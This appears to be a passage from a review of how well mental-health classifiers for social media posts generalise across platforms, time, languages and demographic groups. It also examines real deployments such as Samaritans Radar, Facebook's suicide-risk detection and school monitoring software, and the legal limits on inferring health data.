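Islam and colleagues found no outside benchmark with the same six categories as their model, so they tested it on depression against everything else, using data from the 2025 eRisk competition. Recall for depression was 0.860, close to the 0.892 on their own test set, but F1 fell from 0.898 to 0.699. The eRisk recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.59, down from 0.904, so roughly four in ten of the model's depression labels were wrong.

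A change in the class mix could explain that drop. On its own test set, the model wrongly labelled 22 of the 465 non-depression texts as depression, a false positive rate of 4.7%. At that rate, precision would fall to 0.59 if about 7% of the eRisk cases were depressed. If the true share was higher, the model's false positive rate must also have risen.

The test was probably small, too. Islam and colleagues give four recall figures for this data, from two models with and without the stress category: 0.86, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.92. All are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 depression cases. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for a recall of 0.86 would run from 0.74 to 0.93. The task also had only two classes, so it can't show whether the model still confuses anxiety with PTSD, or depression with suicidal ideation, on new data.

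In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) kept four categories: normal, depression, anxiety and stress. They trained several models on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. These are the results for RoBERTa.

| Test data | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Macro F1 | AUC |
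|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, same collection | 93.6% | about 57% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Reddit comments | 76.8% | about 81% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Tweets | 46.0% | 43.6% | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The Reddit figure in the third column is calculated from the F1 that Pall and Yadav report for a program that always answers "normal". That program would be more than 77% accurate, so a classifier's drop to 77% is more serious than it looks.

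The model was also badly overconfident. On tweets, it gave its chosen label an average probability of roughly 97% but was right 46% of the time. Pall and Yadav reduced the overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on some labelled posts from the new platform. This brings the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy but hardly changes how it ranks posts, so AUC stayed about the same.

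These results probably overstate the effect of changing platforms, because both outside datasets were labelled for emotions, not mental health. Pall and Yadav converted the labels: sadness, grief and disappointment became depression, fear became anxiety, and anger became stress. A post expressing disappointment at a football result would therefore count as depression. They merged the categories in several ways, found similar losses each time, and concluded that the conversion wasn't responsible. But every version still treats ordinary sadness or anger as a sign of a condition, so this check can't rule out the conversion as a cause of the losses.

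Their retraining experiment has the same ambiguity. Further training on 625 Reddit comments raised RoBERTa's AUC on Reddit from 0.63 to 0.86, and further training on 286 tweets raised its AUC on Twitter from 0.61 to 0.81. The model may have adapted to short, casual text (the Kaggle posts averaged 118 words and the Reddit comments 13.5), or it may have learned that the "stress" label now meant anger. Either way, a few hundred labelled posts from the target platform improved performance substantially.

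Hasan and Saquer's *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* reports a much smaller drop in performance. Its binary model, which separates posts about any mental disorder from controls, had an F1 of 99.54% on held-out posts from the ten forums used in training and 95.96% on 24,000 posts from five other forums. The second score is still high, although it falls short of 100% by about nine times as much as the first.

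Held-out subreddits are a mild test, though. The new mental-health forums were r/BPD, r/SocialAnxiety and r/offmychest, and the control forums were r/travel and r/geopolitics. Hasan and Saquer took both sets from the same site, with the same cut-off date and filters. A model that had learned to separate personal accounts of distress from posts about cycling and politics could also separate them from posts about travel and geopolitics.

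### The same people on two channels

When a model does worse on a second platform, the cause may be the platform or the people who use it. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, ruled out the second cause by collecting Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 American adults, who also filled in questionnaires. Their writing differed a good deal between the two platforms. They wrote about leisure and pleasant feelings on Facebook and confirmed plans by text.

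Liu and colleagues then applied existing models trained on Facebook posts to both kinds of text. For depression, the predictions of a model based on words and topics correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.36 on Facebook and 0.29 on text messages. For a model using RoBERTa's representations of the text, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between Facebook and text messages for either model, and concluded that models trained on Facebook can be used on text messages.

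That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 120 people. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about 0.07 to 0.41, and for 0.08 from about −0.10 to 0.26. The data are therefore consistent both with a model that transfers perfectly and with one that loses nearly all its accuracy. The word-based result is more encouraging, and the drop from 0.36 to 0.29 may partly reflect the smaller amount of text, since the median participant had written 12,800 words on Facebook and 3,607 in text messages.

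### How long a diagnosis label lasts

A dataset's labels can also go out of date. Someone who tweeted "I was diagnosed with depression" in 2014 keeps the depression label for as long as researchers use the data, even after recovering. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) collected tweets up to 2021 from the Twitter users in the 2015 competition. They found 444 of the 477 people in the depression group, but only 172 of the 872 controls.

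The study split the years into three periods. In one experiment, a researcher read up to 30 tweets per person from a given period and judged whether they contained evidence of depression. These were the tweets that had done most to raise a classifier's depression score. In another experiment, a simple word-based classifier learned to separate cases from controls, using equal numbers of each and 250 tweets per person.

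| Period | Depression group with evidence | Controls with evidence | AUC, trained and tested in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0.68 |

Evidence of depression became about half as common, yet the classifier did nearly as well as before. If the people without evidence write just like controls, the classifier can only guess about them (an AUC of 0.5). The first period's figures then imply an AUC of 0.78 for the people with evidence, and the last period's AUC should be 0.39 × 0.78 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.61, but it was 0.68.

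Harrigian and Dredze offer two explanations. Thirty tweets may be too few to reveal someone's depression, and the readers' judgements were unreliable. Agreement between the main reader and two others was only 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa. The second, more worrying explanation is that the classifier detects something else about people who announce a diagnosis. Many in the depression group tweeted openly about sex, drugs and family fights, and kept doing so for years. A model that detects this habit would score just as well after the depression had gone.

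Fans of Harry Styles and Demi Lovato were also unusually common in the depression group, and daily horoscope tweets were unusually common among the controls. Harrigian and Dredze filtered out such tweets before training, but they had found them only by reading the posts that influenced the model's decisions.

Their results also suggest that retraining on recent posts may not help. Models trained on the two later periods scored 0.65 and 0.66 on the 2012–2015 tweets, while the model trained on that period scored 0.71. On the later tweets, the oldest model did about as well as the newer ones. Recent posts with outdated labels may therefore be worse training data than old posts with labels from around the time of diagnosis. Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording when each diagnosis was made and which other conditions the person mentions.

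Words also change meaning over time. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) examines this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health professionals asked computational researchers to use web data to track a feared mental-health crisis. In 2018, "I've been isolating" would often have meant withdrawing from friends, but in 2020 it usually meant quarantining. A model trained on the older posts could show a rise in depression that came partly from the new meaning.

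### Chinese and English

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. Jin and colleagues built MATCHA, a Weibo dataset that can be compared with Twitter-STMHD, an earlier dataset of English tweets. Both have enough data to compare four conditions: depression, bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

Jin and colleagues counted words in 73 categories, such as sadness or leisure. For each condition, they divided a category's frequency among people with the condition by its frequency among controls on the same platform, then took the natural logarithm. If sadness words were twice as common in the depression group as among controls, the value would be ln 2, or 0.69. This gave each group a profile of 73 numbers, and they measured how closely the profiles correlated.

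The profiles grouped by platform, with the Weibo depression group closer to other Weibo groups, such as OCD, than to the Twitter depression group. Posting hours, symptoms and life events mostly followed the same pattern. Compared with their own controls, Weibo users with a condition showed larger increases in words for negative emotion, anxiety and sadness than Twitter users did. They also wrote more about the present, while the Twitter groups wrote relatively more about the past. If a classifier depends on such patterns, they could differ more between these platforms than between depression and OCD.

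Language is only one possible cause. The Weibo data include posts from communities devoted to each disorder, where people naturally write more about symptoms, while the Twitter users were found through tweets reporting a diagnosis. The symptom comparison also uses different software for each language. The Chinese software had a macro F1 of 0.56 on its test set, against 0.89 for the English software. Jin and colleagues say their design can't separate culture from platform, language or sampling.

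The same label can even cover both people writing about themselves and people writing about a relative. For ADHD and autism, Jin and colleagues accepted posts by relatives as evidence of a diagnosis, and these two groups used "she" and "he" and mentioned family more often than controls did. A model trained on them would partly learn how parents write about their children, which is of little use for recognising an autistic adult on another platform.

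## Which conditions and which people are misread

Accuracy and F1 count a missed suicidal post as no worse than a stress post labelled "anxiety". A cost matrix instead assigns a value to the harm done by one error of each kind. It has the same rows and columns as the confusion matrix, with zeros for correct labels. Multiplying each error count by its harm value and adding the results gives a model's total cost.

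The six-category model of Islam and colleagues mislabelled 84 of its 697 test posts, including 15 suicidal posts. Weighting each of those 15 errors by r and every other error by 1 gives a weighted total of 15r + 69.

| Cost of a missed suicidal post (r) | Total cost | Share due to the 15 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 18% |
| 5 | 144 | 52% |
| 10 | 219 | 68% |
| 50 | 819 | 92% |

The value of r is a judgement about harm, so it can't be calculated from a test set. Choosing a model by accuracy in effect sets r to 1, which hardly anyone would defend.

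### What the ratio changes

The choice of model can depend on r, the number of other errors that one missed suicidal post counts as. In the five-category test, which leaves out stress, Islam and colleagues' RoBERTa made 56 errors, including 14 missed suicidal posts. MentalBERT's published recalls imply 61 errors, including 13 missed suicidal posts. The weighted error totals are 14r + 42 for RoBERTa and 13r + 48 for MentalBERT, so MentalBERT has the lower total when r is above 6, despite its lower accuracy. That advantage depends on a single suicidal post, so it illustrates the method but is no reason to prefer MentalBERT. With six categories, RoBERTa has the lower total at every value of r.

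The ratio r, the harm of missing a suicidal post divided by the harm of a false alarm, matters more for the threshold. If a post has probability p of being suicidal, ignoring it does p × r harm on average and flagging it does 1 − p, with one false alarm counted as 1. Flagging does less harm when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 50% at r = 1, 9% at r = 10 and 2% at r = 50. This works only if the probabilities are right, so a 9% threshold would mean very little for a model as overconfident as the one Pall and Yadav moved to Twitter.

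A cruder way to lower the threshold is to treat every "depression" label as "suicidal" too. In the six-category test this would catch 14 of the 15 missed posts, but it would also mislabel 207 posts that the model had correctly labelled as depression. It reduces the weighted error total only if r is above about 15. At r = 10 the total rises from 219 to 286, and at r = 20 it falls from 369 to 296.

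*Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk* reports a similar effect in models that estimate suicide risk from patient data. In groups where suicide was rare, valuing recall ten times as much as precision generally moved the best cut-off from the top 0.1% of risk scores to the top 1%, though only for the most precise models.

On a real feed, using no classifier can have a lower total penalty under the cost matrix than using one. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, 500 of them suicidal, a model with a recall of 0.82 that wrongly flags 4.2% of the rest would miss 90 suicidal posts and raise about 4,180 false alarms. At r = 10, each miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, so the model's total penalty is about 5,080, compared with 5,000 for flagging nothing. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.5%, its penalty would drop to about 1,400.

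### What each confusion can do

**Suicidal posts classified as depression** account for 14 of the 15 misses. The harm depends on what the platform does with each label. If it shows the same helpline message for both, the confusion hardly matters. If it sends only posts labeled suicidal to a person for urgent review, the misread posts get no review. Some of the 14 may not have been urgent. Islam and colleagues extracted the phrase "days free cutting" from the missed posts, which sounds like someone counting days since they last hurt themselves.

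**Bipolar disorder misread as depression** doesn't appear among the 84 errors because the model has no bipolar category, so it has to give posts by people with bipolar disorder another label. Models with a bipolar category are also prone to this error, since people with bipolar disorder go through depressive episodes and write about them much as anyone with depression would. A history of mania or hypomania separates the two diagnoses, but a post written during a depressive episode may never mention it.

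Mistaking bipolar disorder for depression matters for treatment because antidepressants taken without a mood stabiliser can set off mania in some people with bipolar disorder. The size of this risk is disputed, but prescribers are supposed to ask about past manic episodes first. A doctor who asks would catch a classifier's mistake. The danger is greater when the label reaches someone who won't ask, such as a user who reads "signs of depression" and orders antidepressants online, or a service that sends people straight to a depression programme.

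The classifier **labelled controls as ill** in three of 71 cases. This error looks minor in the test but could be the most common kind in use. At that rate, 95,000 ordinary posts would produce about 4,000 wrong labels. People may be puzzled or upset by a message about their mental health, and the harm could be greater if the label reached an employer or insurer. The label would also be hard to contest, because there was no original examination for a second one to correct.

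### The dispute over false alarms

Islam and colleagues prioritize recall because they think missing suicidal ideation or PTSD is riskier in practice than "occasional false positives". That fits the "clinically favorable" false alarm about a suicide hotline. Nearly all the posts wrongly flagged as suicidal in the test were depression posts, so a moderator might well want to see most of them.

The argument is weaker for a real feed, where suicidal posts are so rare that false positives are no longer "occasional". Pall and Yadav warn that large numbers of false positives may contribute to alert fatigue, in which reviewers who see mostly false alarms start to ignore all alerts.

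When reviewers can't read every flagged post, false alarms cause them to miss suicidal posts, even if they never tire. Suppose they can read 1,000 flagged posts from the 100,000. The model with 0.82 recall and a 4.2% false-positive rate flags about 4,590, so a random 1,000 of them would contain about 89 suicidal posts. A second model with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags about 800, so the reviewers can read them all and find 300 suicidal posts. Reading the highest-scoring posts first would help the first model, but its recall of 0.82 would still include flagged posts that reviewers may never read.

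False alarms can also harm the person flagged. One falsely flagged post seems to have come from someone asking how to support a suicidal friend, who may not welcome a call about their own safety. People who learn that a platform reacts this way may stop posting about such things. They would then lose support from other users, and the classifier would have fewer posts to analyze.

I think most of this disagreement is about what happens after a post is flagged. A mistaken helpline banner that only the user sees takes up a few seconds, but a mistaken police visit could do a lot of harm. If a missed suicidal post counts as 10 units of harm, the 20 false flags do as much total harm as the 15 misses when each false flag counts as 7.5. Islam and colleagues propose having people review flags, which reduces the harm of a false alarm to the user but makes more work for the reviewers.

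### Depression models by gender and race

These calculations assume a model makes errors at the same rate for everyone. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, tested that assumption on two sets of Twitter users with self-reported depression diagnoses and matched controls, one of 950 people and one of 2,800. Neither dataset recorded race, so they inferred race and gender from the tweets with software that was 82% to 83% accurate, and kept only people it classified with over 95% confidence. They then trained simple word-based classifiers on 100 random resamplings of the users. They had to combine the groups other than White because those groups were so small.

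| Group | F1, smaller dataset | F1, larger dataset | F1, larger dataset with groups balanced evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues' results vary by dataset, though they conclude that the classifiers do worse on people of colour in general. Women of colour had the lowest score in one dataset and the highest in the other, while men of colour showed the reverse. We would expect such swings from very small groups (the smaller dataset's training portion contained no Hispanic men). F1 also depends on the share of people in each group who are depressed, and the datasets' makers matched controls on age and gender but not on race.

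Balancing the groups narrowed the gap mainly by making the model worse for everyone else, as Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge. Men of colour gained 0.03, while White women and White men each lost 0.15. In another experiment, every group had the same number of training users, but errors were still more common for people of colour, so differences in group size alone don't explain the gap.

Some of the rest may come from what the models learned. Aguirre and Dredze's *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (2021) sorted the same users' tweets into topics. Among men of colour in the larger dataset, tweets about the band One Direction were typical of the depression group, but tweets about mental health were not. About 95% of that group's use of the One Direction topic came from people the model misclassified. In the smaller dataset, a topic of African American English was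 also common among misclassified users. Aguirre and Dredze attribute this to the model having seen too few examples of it.

### Depression that the words don't show

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) is a better-designed comparison of 434 Black and 434 White Americans, matched on age and gender. Participants reported their own race, filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. The groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 and 14,300 words.

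White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants with more severe depression did not. Use of five clusters of negative words, on themes such as worthlessness and not belonging, also rose with depression only among White participants. Rai and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

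| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 explains about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and 0.13 explains under 2%. With 434 people in each group, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.47 and 0.04 to 0.22, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black participants' posts didn't help, so the problem is harder to fix than an unbalanced dataset.

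Two replies dispute the suggestion by Rai and colleagues that depression may not show in Black people's language. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public, and that people who face prejudice may share feelings of depression only in private conversations. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that Rai and colleagues used BERT only to turn posts into numbers, when retraining it on the task usually works better. Wang also finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones.

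The odd result may be noise, since 0.20 and 0.13 are not significantly different with samples this size. The point about retraining is fair, though a few hundred people is not much to retrain a language model on. De Freitas's objection seems the strongest, and Rai has offered a similar explanation, telling Penn Today that stigma may keep signs of depression off social media. But the objection is to a claim about language. Whether or not it is right, a company that scans public posts will miss more depressed Black users than White ones. Programs that watch for rises in depression across a population would have the same problem, and De Choudhury told Science News that this could have "profound public health implications".

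### Audits of language models

Large language models are trained on far more varied text, so they might misread fewer people. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a version of RoBERTa trained on mental-health text, using transcripts of about 185 clinical interviews rather than social media posts. RoBERTa identified 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. GPT-4o-mini, given one example, identified 81% of the women and 74% of the men.

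Junias and colleagues measure fairness by the difference in recall between groups, so a model that finds the same share of depressed men and women gets a perfect score of 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 when its prompt included three examples and an instruction to treat people equally. The published figures imply that, with this prompt, it wrongly flagged about 38% of men and 22% of women who did not have depression.

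A model that labels everyone depressed would get a perfect score on this fairness measure. One corrected version of RoBERTa scored at least 0.97 for fairness between racial groups and found at least 98% of the depressed people in each group, but it also flagged roughly 85% of the people who weren't depressed.

Other audits keep the text constant and change only the person described. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language-model configurations on 1,152 short fictional case descriptions. When the symptoms clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models nearly always diagnosed it. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the patient's stated race changed the diagnosis. The odds of a major depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with identical symptoms, and 9.6 times as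 high for Latine patients.

McCalla and colleagues describe this as "over 6 times more likely", which overstates the difference. If the models diagnosed depression in 20% of White patients, odds 6.1 times as high would mean about 60% of Black patients, three times the rate. That is still a very large effect from one word. The ambiguous cases have no single right answer, so the study shows that the models treated the groups differently, but not which group they misread.

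The effect can be much smaller. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that a small open model, OLMo-7B, rated depression risk from hospital notes 4.3% higher for Black than for White patients and 3.6% higher for women than for men. *HALF* (2025) applies the method to posts used in suicide-risk research, removing personal details and then adding 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age to see whether a model's answer changes.

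*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found significantly more errors on men's posts than on women's in all 18 combinations of model and positive or negative sentiment, and the language models it tested had the same weakness. Posts rarely state the writer's race, but a model may respond to how people write. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles and found that emotion models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation alone doesn't prove a misreading, because neighbourhoods might actually differ in how angry their tweets are. But a classifier that counts anger as "stress", as Pall and Yadav's test labels did, would carry any such error into its mental-health labels.

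### Too few people in each cell

Nearly all audits that use real people's text cover only depression. To learn whether a classifier confuses bipolar disorder with depression more often in Black men than in White women, researchers would have to split each condition's test cases by race and gender, and most test sets are far too small for that.

Some groups in the audits above are very small. Junias and colleagues had 21 White, nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression. RoBERTa's recall for the Hispanic group was zero because it missed all three people. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports zero recall for Black patients in some tests, but one of its test groups contains only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so recall for Black patients in that group could only be 0% or 100%.

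If a model actually finds 70% of PTSD cases in one group and 60% in another, a study needs about 350 PTSD cases from each group in its test set to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Islam and colleagues' test set has 41 PTSD posts in all. Hasan and colleagues' has 3,000 posts per category, which would be enough for many comparisons, but Reddit doesn't record its users' race or gender. Inferring them from the text, as Aguirre and colleagues did, leaves out people whose writing lacks the patterns the software uses to identify their group, and a depression classifier may misread those people most.

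Larger samples wouldn't help if the labels were also biased. McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnosed depression more readily in women than in men with the same symptoms, and schizophrenia more readily in African American patients whose symptoms pointed to a mood disorder. A classifier trained on those diagnoses would learn the same biases, and an audit that used them as the correct answers would count the classifier's mistakes as correct.

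## What happened when such predictions were acted on

Since 2014, a charity, several technology companies and thousands of American school districts have used systems that flag posts, and have had to decide who sees the flags and what those people do about them. These systems mostly look for signs of suicide, self-harm or other danger. The consequences of their errors are only partly recorded.

### Samaritans Radar

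Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a free Twitter add-on called Radar on 29 October 2014. Radar searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for set phrases. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone" among them. When Radar found one of these phrases, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans says on its website that Radar was meant to give people a second chance to notice a worrying tweet from a friend.

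Nobody told the people who wrote the tweets that they were being monitored. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* describes an exemption list that the charity offered first to organisations and later to individuals, but each person had to ask to join. Digiday (2014) reported that 3,000 people had signed up for Radar, which was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, or over 500 per subscriber.

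Digiday also repeated a figure from another news site, The Register, that only 4% of the flagged tweets were genuine. That is 24 mistaken alerts for every correct one, within the range the earlier prevalence calculation gives for rare signals. It is unclear who judged the alerts, and people tweeting trigger phrases to mock the app may have lowered the figure.

Even a more accurate app would have faced the most serious objection, that a stalker or bully could subscribe and get an email whenever the person they were targeting seemed most vulnerable. People with mental health problems also said they would start censoring their tweets, and so lose the support they got from other users.

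Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. In its account of the episode, Samaritans doesn't say whether any alert led to someone getting help.

### Facebook's detection of suicide risk

Facebook began scanning posts for suicide risk in 2017. Its engineers first tried keywords, but people often use the same words in different contexts, as when they complain that homework makes them want to kill themselves (Facebook, 2018). The engineers then switched to a classifier trained on posts that friends and family had reported, with the decisions of Facebook's reviewers as labels.

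According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), Facebook's early model raised too many false alarms to be useful to reviewers. It improved when the team stopped using all other Facebook posts as negative examples and instead used posts that someone had reported but a reviewer had judged harmless. Most of the research datasets take their controls from forums about unrelated topics such as cycling or politics.

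The system also used comments, the time of day and the day of the week. The comment "Tell me where you are" was a sign of imminent danger, while "Call anytime" was typical of less urgent cases. If a post scored high enough, a trained employee read it and could show the writer helpline numbers or, in serious cases, contact the local authorities.

| Source | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
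| Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) | over 100 in a month | welfare checks that began with automatic detection |
| Card | over 1,000 by September 2018 | welfare checks that began with automatic detection |
| MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) | 3,500 in a year | reports that began with automatic detection, outside Europe |
| Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) | over 19,000 in a year | all referrals to emergency services from Facebook and Instagram |

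The last figure, from Facebook's parent company Meta, seems to include posts that users reported, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The two 2018 figures are only about ten weeks apart, so either the programme grew very quickly or the two figures measure different things.

None of these figures shows how often the system was right. The published count of 19,000 referrals would be the same whether one in ten or nine in ten were real emergencies. At one in ten, Meta would have sent responders to 1,900 people in danger and about 17,100 others.

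MPR News reported that Facebook would not disclose its accuracy rate or how many of the 3,500 reports turned out to be emergencies. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, said releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". This is a reason to keep the trigger phrases secret, but it is hard to see how anyone could use a yearly count of false alarms that way.

There is little outside evidence on how well the programme works. Advisory Board (2019) summarises a *New York Times* review of four police reports, which suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, but four cases are too few to establish an error rate. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that there is no public research on the programme's accuracy or effectiveness, and that police officers appear to carry out the checks. Critics therefore worry about what a visit could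 lead to, especially for Black Americans.

### Schools, parents and chatbots

American schools have published more about errors, mostly because public-records laws force them to. Many districts pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or other problems. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her when she edited a friend's college essay, because the essay contained the words "mental health".

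By this measure, about a third of the alerts were correct, compared with 4% for Radar. But the alerts covered several kinds of problem, so the figure isn't the software's precision for suicide risk, and nobody knows how many at-risk students it missed. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

The consequences were more drastic in Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation. That is about one case for every seven alerts. These hospitalisations don't show that the alerts were correct, because the purpose of an evaluation is to find out whether someone is in danger.

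Alerts can also expose information unrelated to safety. Newsday reports that records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, may have revealed to officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity.

In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss examined the websites of 14 companies that sell online monitoring of students to schools. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a human review team. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and seven offered to monitor social media. Two said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police. O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether the monitoring works.

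The Lawrence district has stopped using Gaggle, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports that the district moved to similar software. In 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay the students who are suing it about $113,000 in legal costs for breaking the state's open-records law.

Technology companies now alert families as well. Since July 2026, Meta has told parents who use its supervision tools when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Employees read every flagged chat first and alert the parent even when the meaning is ambiguous. Meta acknowledges that some alerts will be unnecessary but has not published how many. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported in October that the alerts cover Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. Meta is also building a way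 to contact emergency services about chatbot conversations.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more cautious design for adults. Users choose a friend or relative who may be contacted, a choice Radar didn't give the people it monitored, and that person has to accept. If the software detects a serious concern, the user sees a notice that the contact may be notified, and a trained reviewer then decides whether to send the message. The message gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

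### Risk flags and condition labels

These systems all flag danger and do not diagnose conditions such as bipolar disorder or PTSD. Facebook's engineers said they were not trying to make a diagnosis. This section includes no documented case of a social media platform, school or insurer assigning diagnoses from people's posts, but a company could be doing so privately, for instance to price insurance or target advertising.

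The difference affects how well human review can work. A reviewer can see why the software flagged "I've written the letters, goodbye", but usually can't tell whether a post labelled "bipolar disorder" is labelled correctly, since the post may not mention past mania. Reviewers can therefore catch many of the errors in a suicide-risk system, but they would mostly have to trust a system that assigned diagnoses.

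### What users think

In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 social media users in the UK about software that would analyse Facebook posts for depression and show people advertisements for charities' mental health services.

| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Do you support this use of software? | 60% |
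| Would you consent to it for your own posts? | 44% |
| Would you be comfortable with it without your explicit consent? | 15% |

Many people seem to like the idea better for others than for themselves. The respondents were also slightly less comfortable with a person analysing their posts than with an algorithm (average ratings of 2.25 and 2.68 out of 5). That is awkward for Meta and OpenAI, which rely mainly on human readers to guard against false alarms, although people may feel differently about a reader who is trying to prevent a suicide.

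The survey isn't representative. Ford and colleagues advertised it through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. But these are the people such a system would look for, and their answers are also relevant to its accuracy. Only 23% thought that a recent low mood would show in their public activity, and 33 of the 44 who answered a question about how much they posted when very low said they posted less than usual.

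People object less to statistics about groups. Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016), in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, held focus groups with 26 Twitter users, 16 of whom had been diagnosed with depression. Most accepted using public tweets to track depression across a population if the results were aggregated. Many said that anyone who tweets publicly gives up privacy. Some wrongly believed that old tweets could no longer be accessed, so their acceptance may have rested partly on a misunderstanding. The participants were mostly young men from the western United States.

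### Legal limits

Radar led to an early official opinion on whether the law protects conclusions that software draws from public posts. In December 2014 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, wrote to Samaritans that Radar processed personal data, that some of it was very likely sensitive information about mental health, and that the app was unlikely to comply with the law. It disagreed with Samaritans' argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter.

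The regulator also treated accuracy as a legal matter. It cited the 4% figure reported in the press and questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair to the people it flagged. It noted that most of the app's testers had some connection to the project.

The law has since become stricter. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that Article 9 also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so an inferred label of "depression" very probably counts. One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". It covers a woman's tweet that she can't sleep, but it is much harder to argue that it covers a diagnosis inferred from that tweet. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but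 only if the person is unable to consent. Facebook kept its detection system out of the EU and, according to Advisory Board, gave data-protection law as the reason.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data such as faces or voices, so it doesn't cover software that analyses only text. The Act's high-risk uses include setting prices for life and health insurance and prioritising emergency calls. A platform that flags posts for its own staff doesn't clearly fit either of these uses.

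Most of the duties for those high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on whether and in what form that proposal was adopted.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to health-care providers, health insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't cover a social media company that infers depression from posts. Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that an algorithm derives from other data and generally requires consent to collect it, but it exempts government agencies. O'Daffer and colleagues note that the federal law on student records lets schools share identifiable information with contractors who do the work of school staff.

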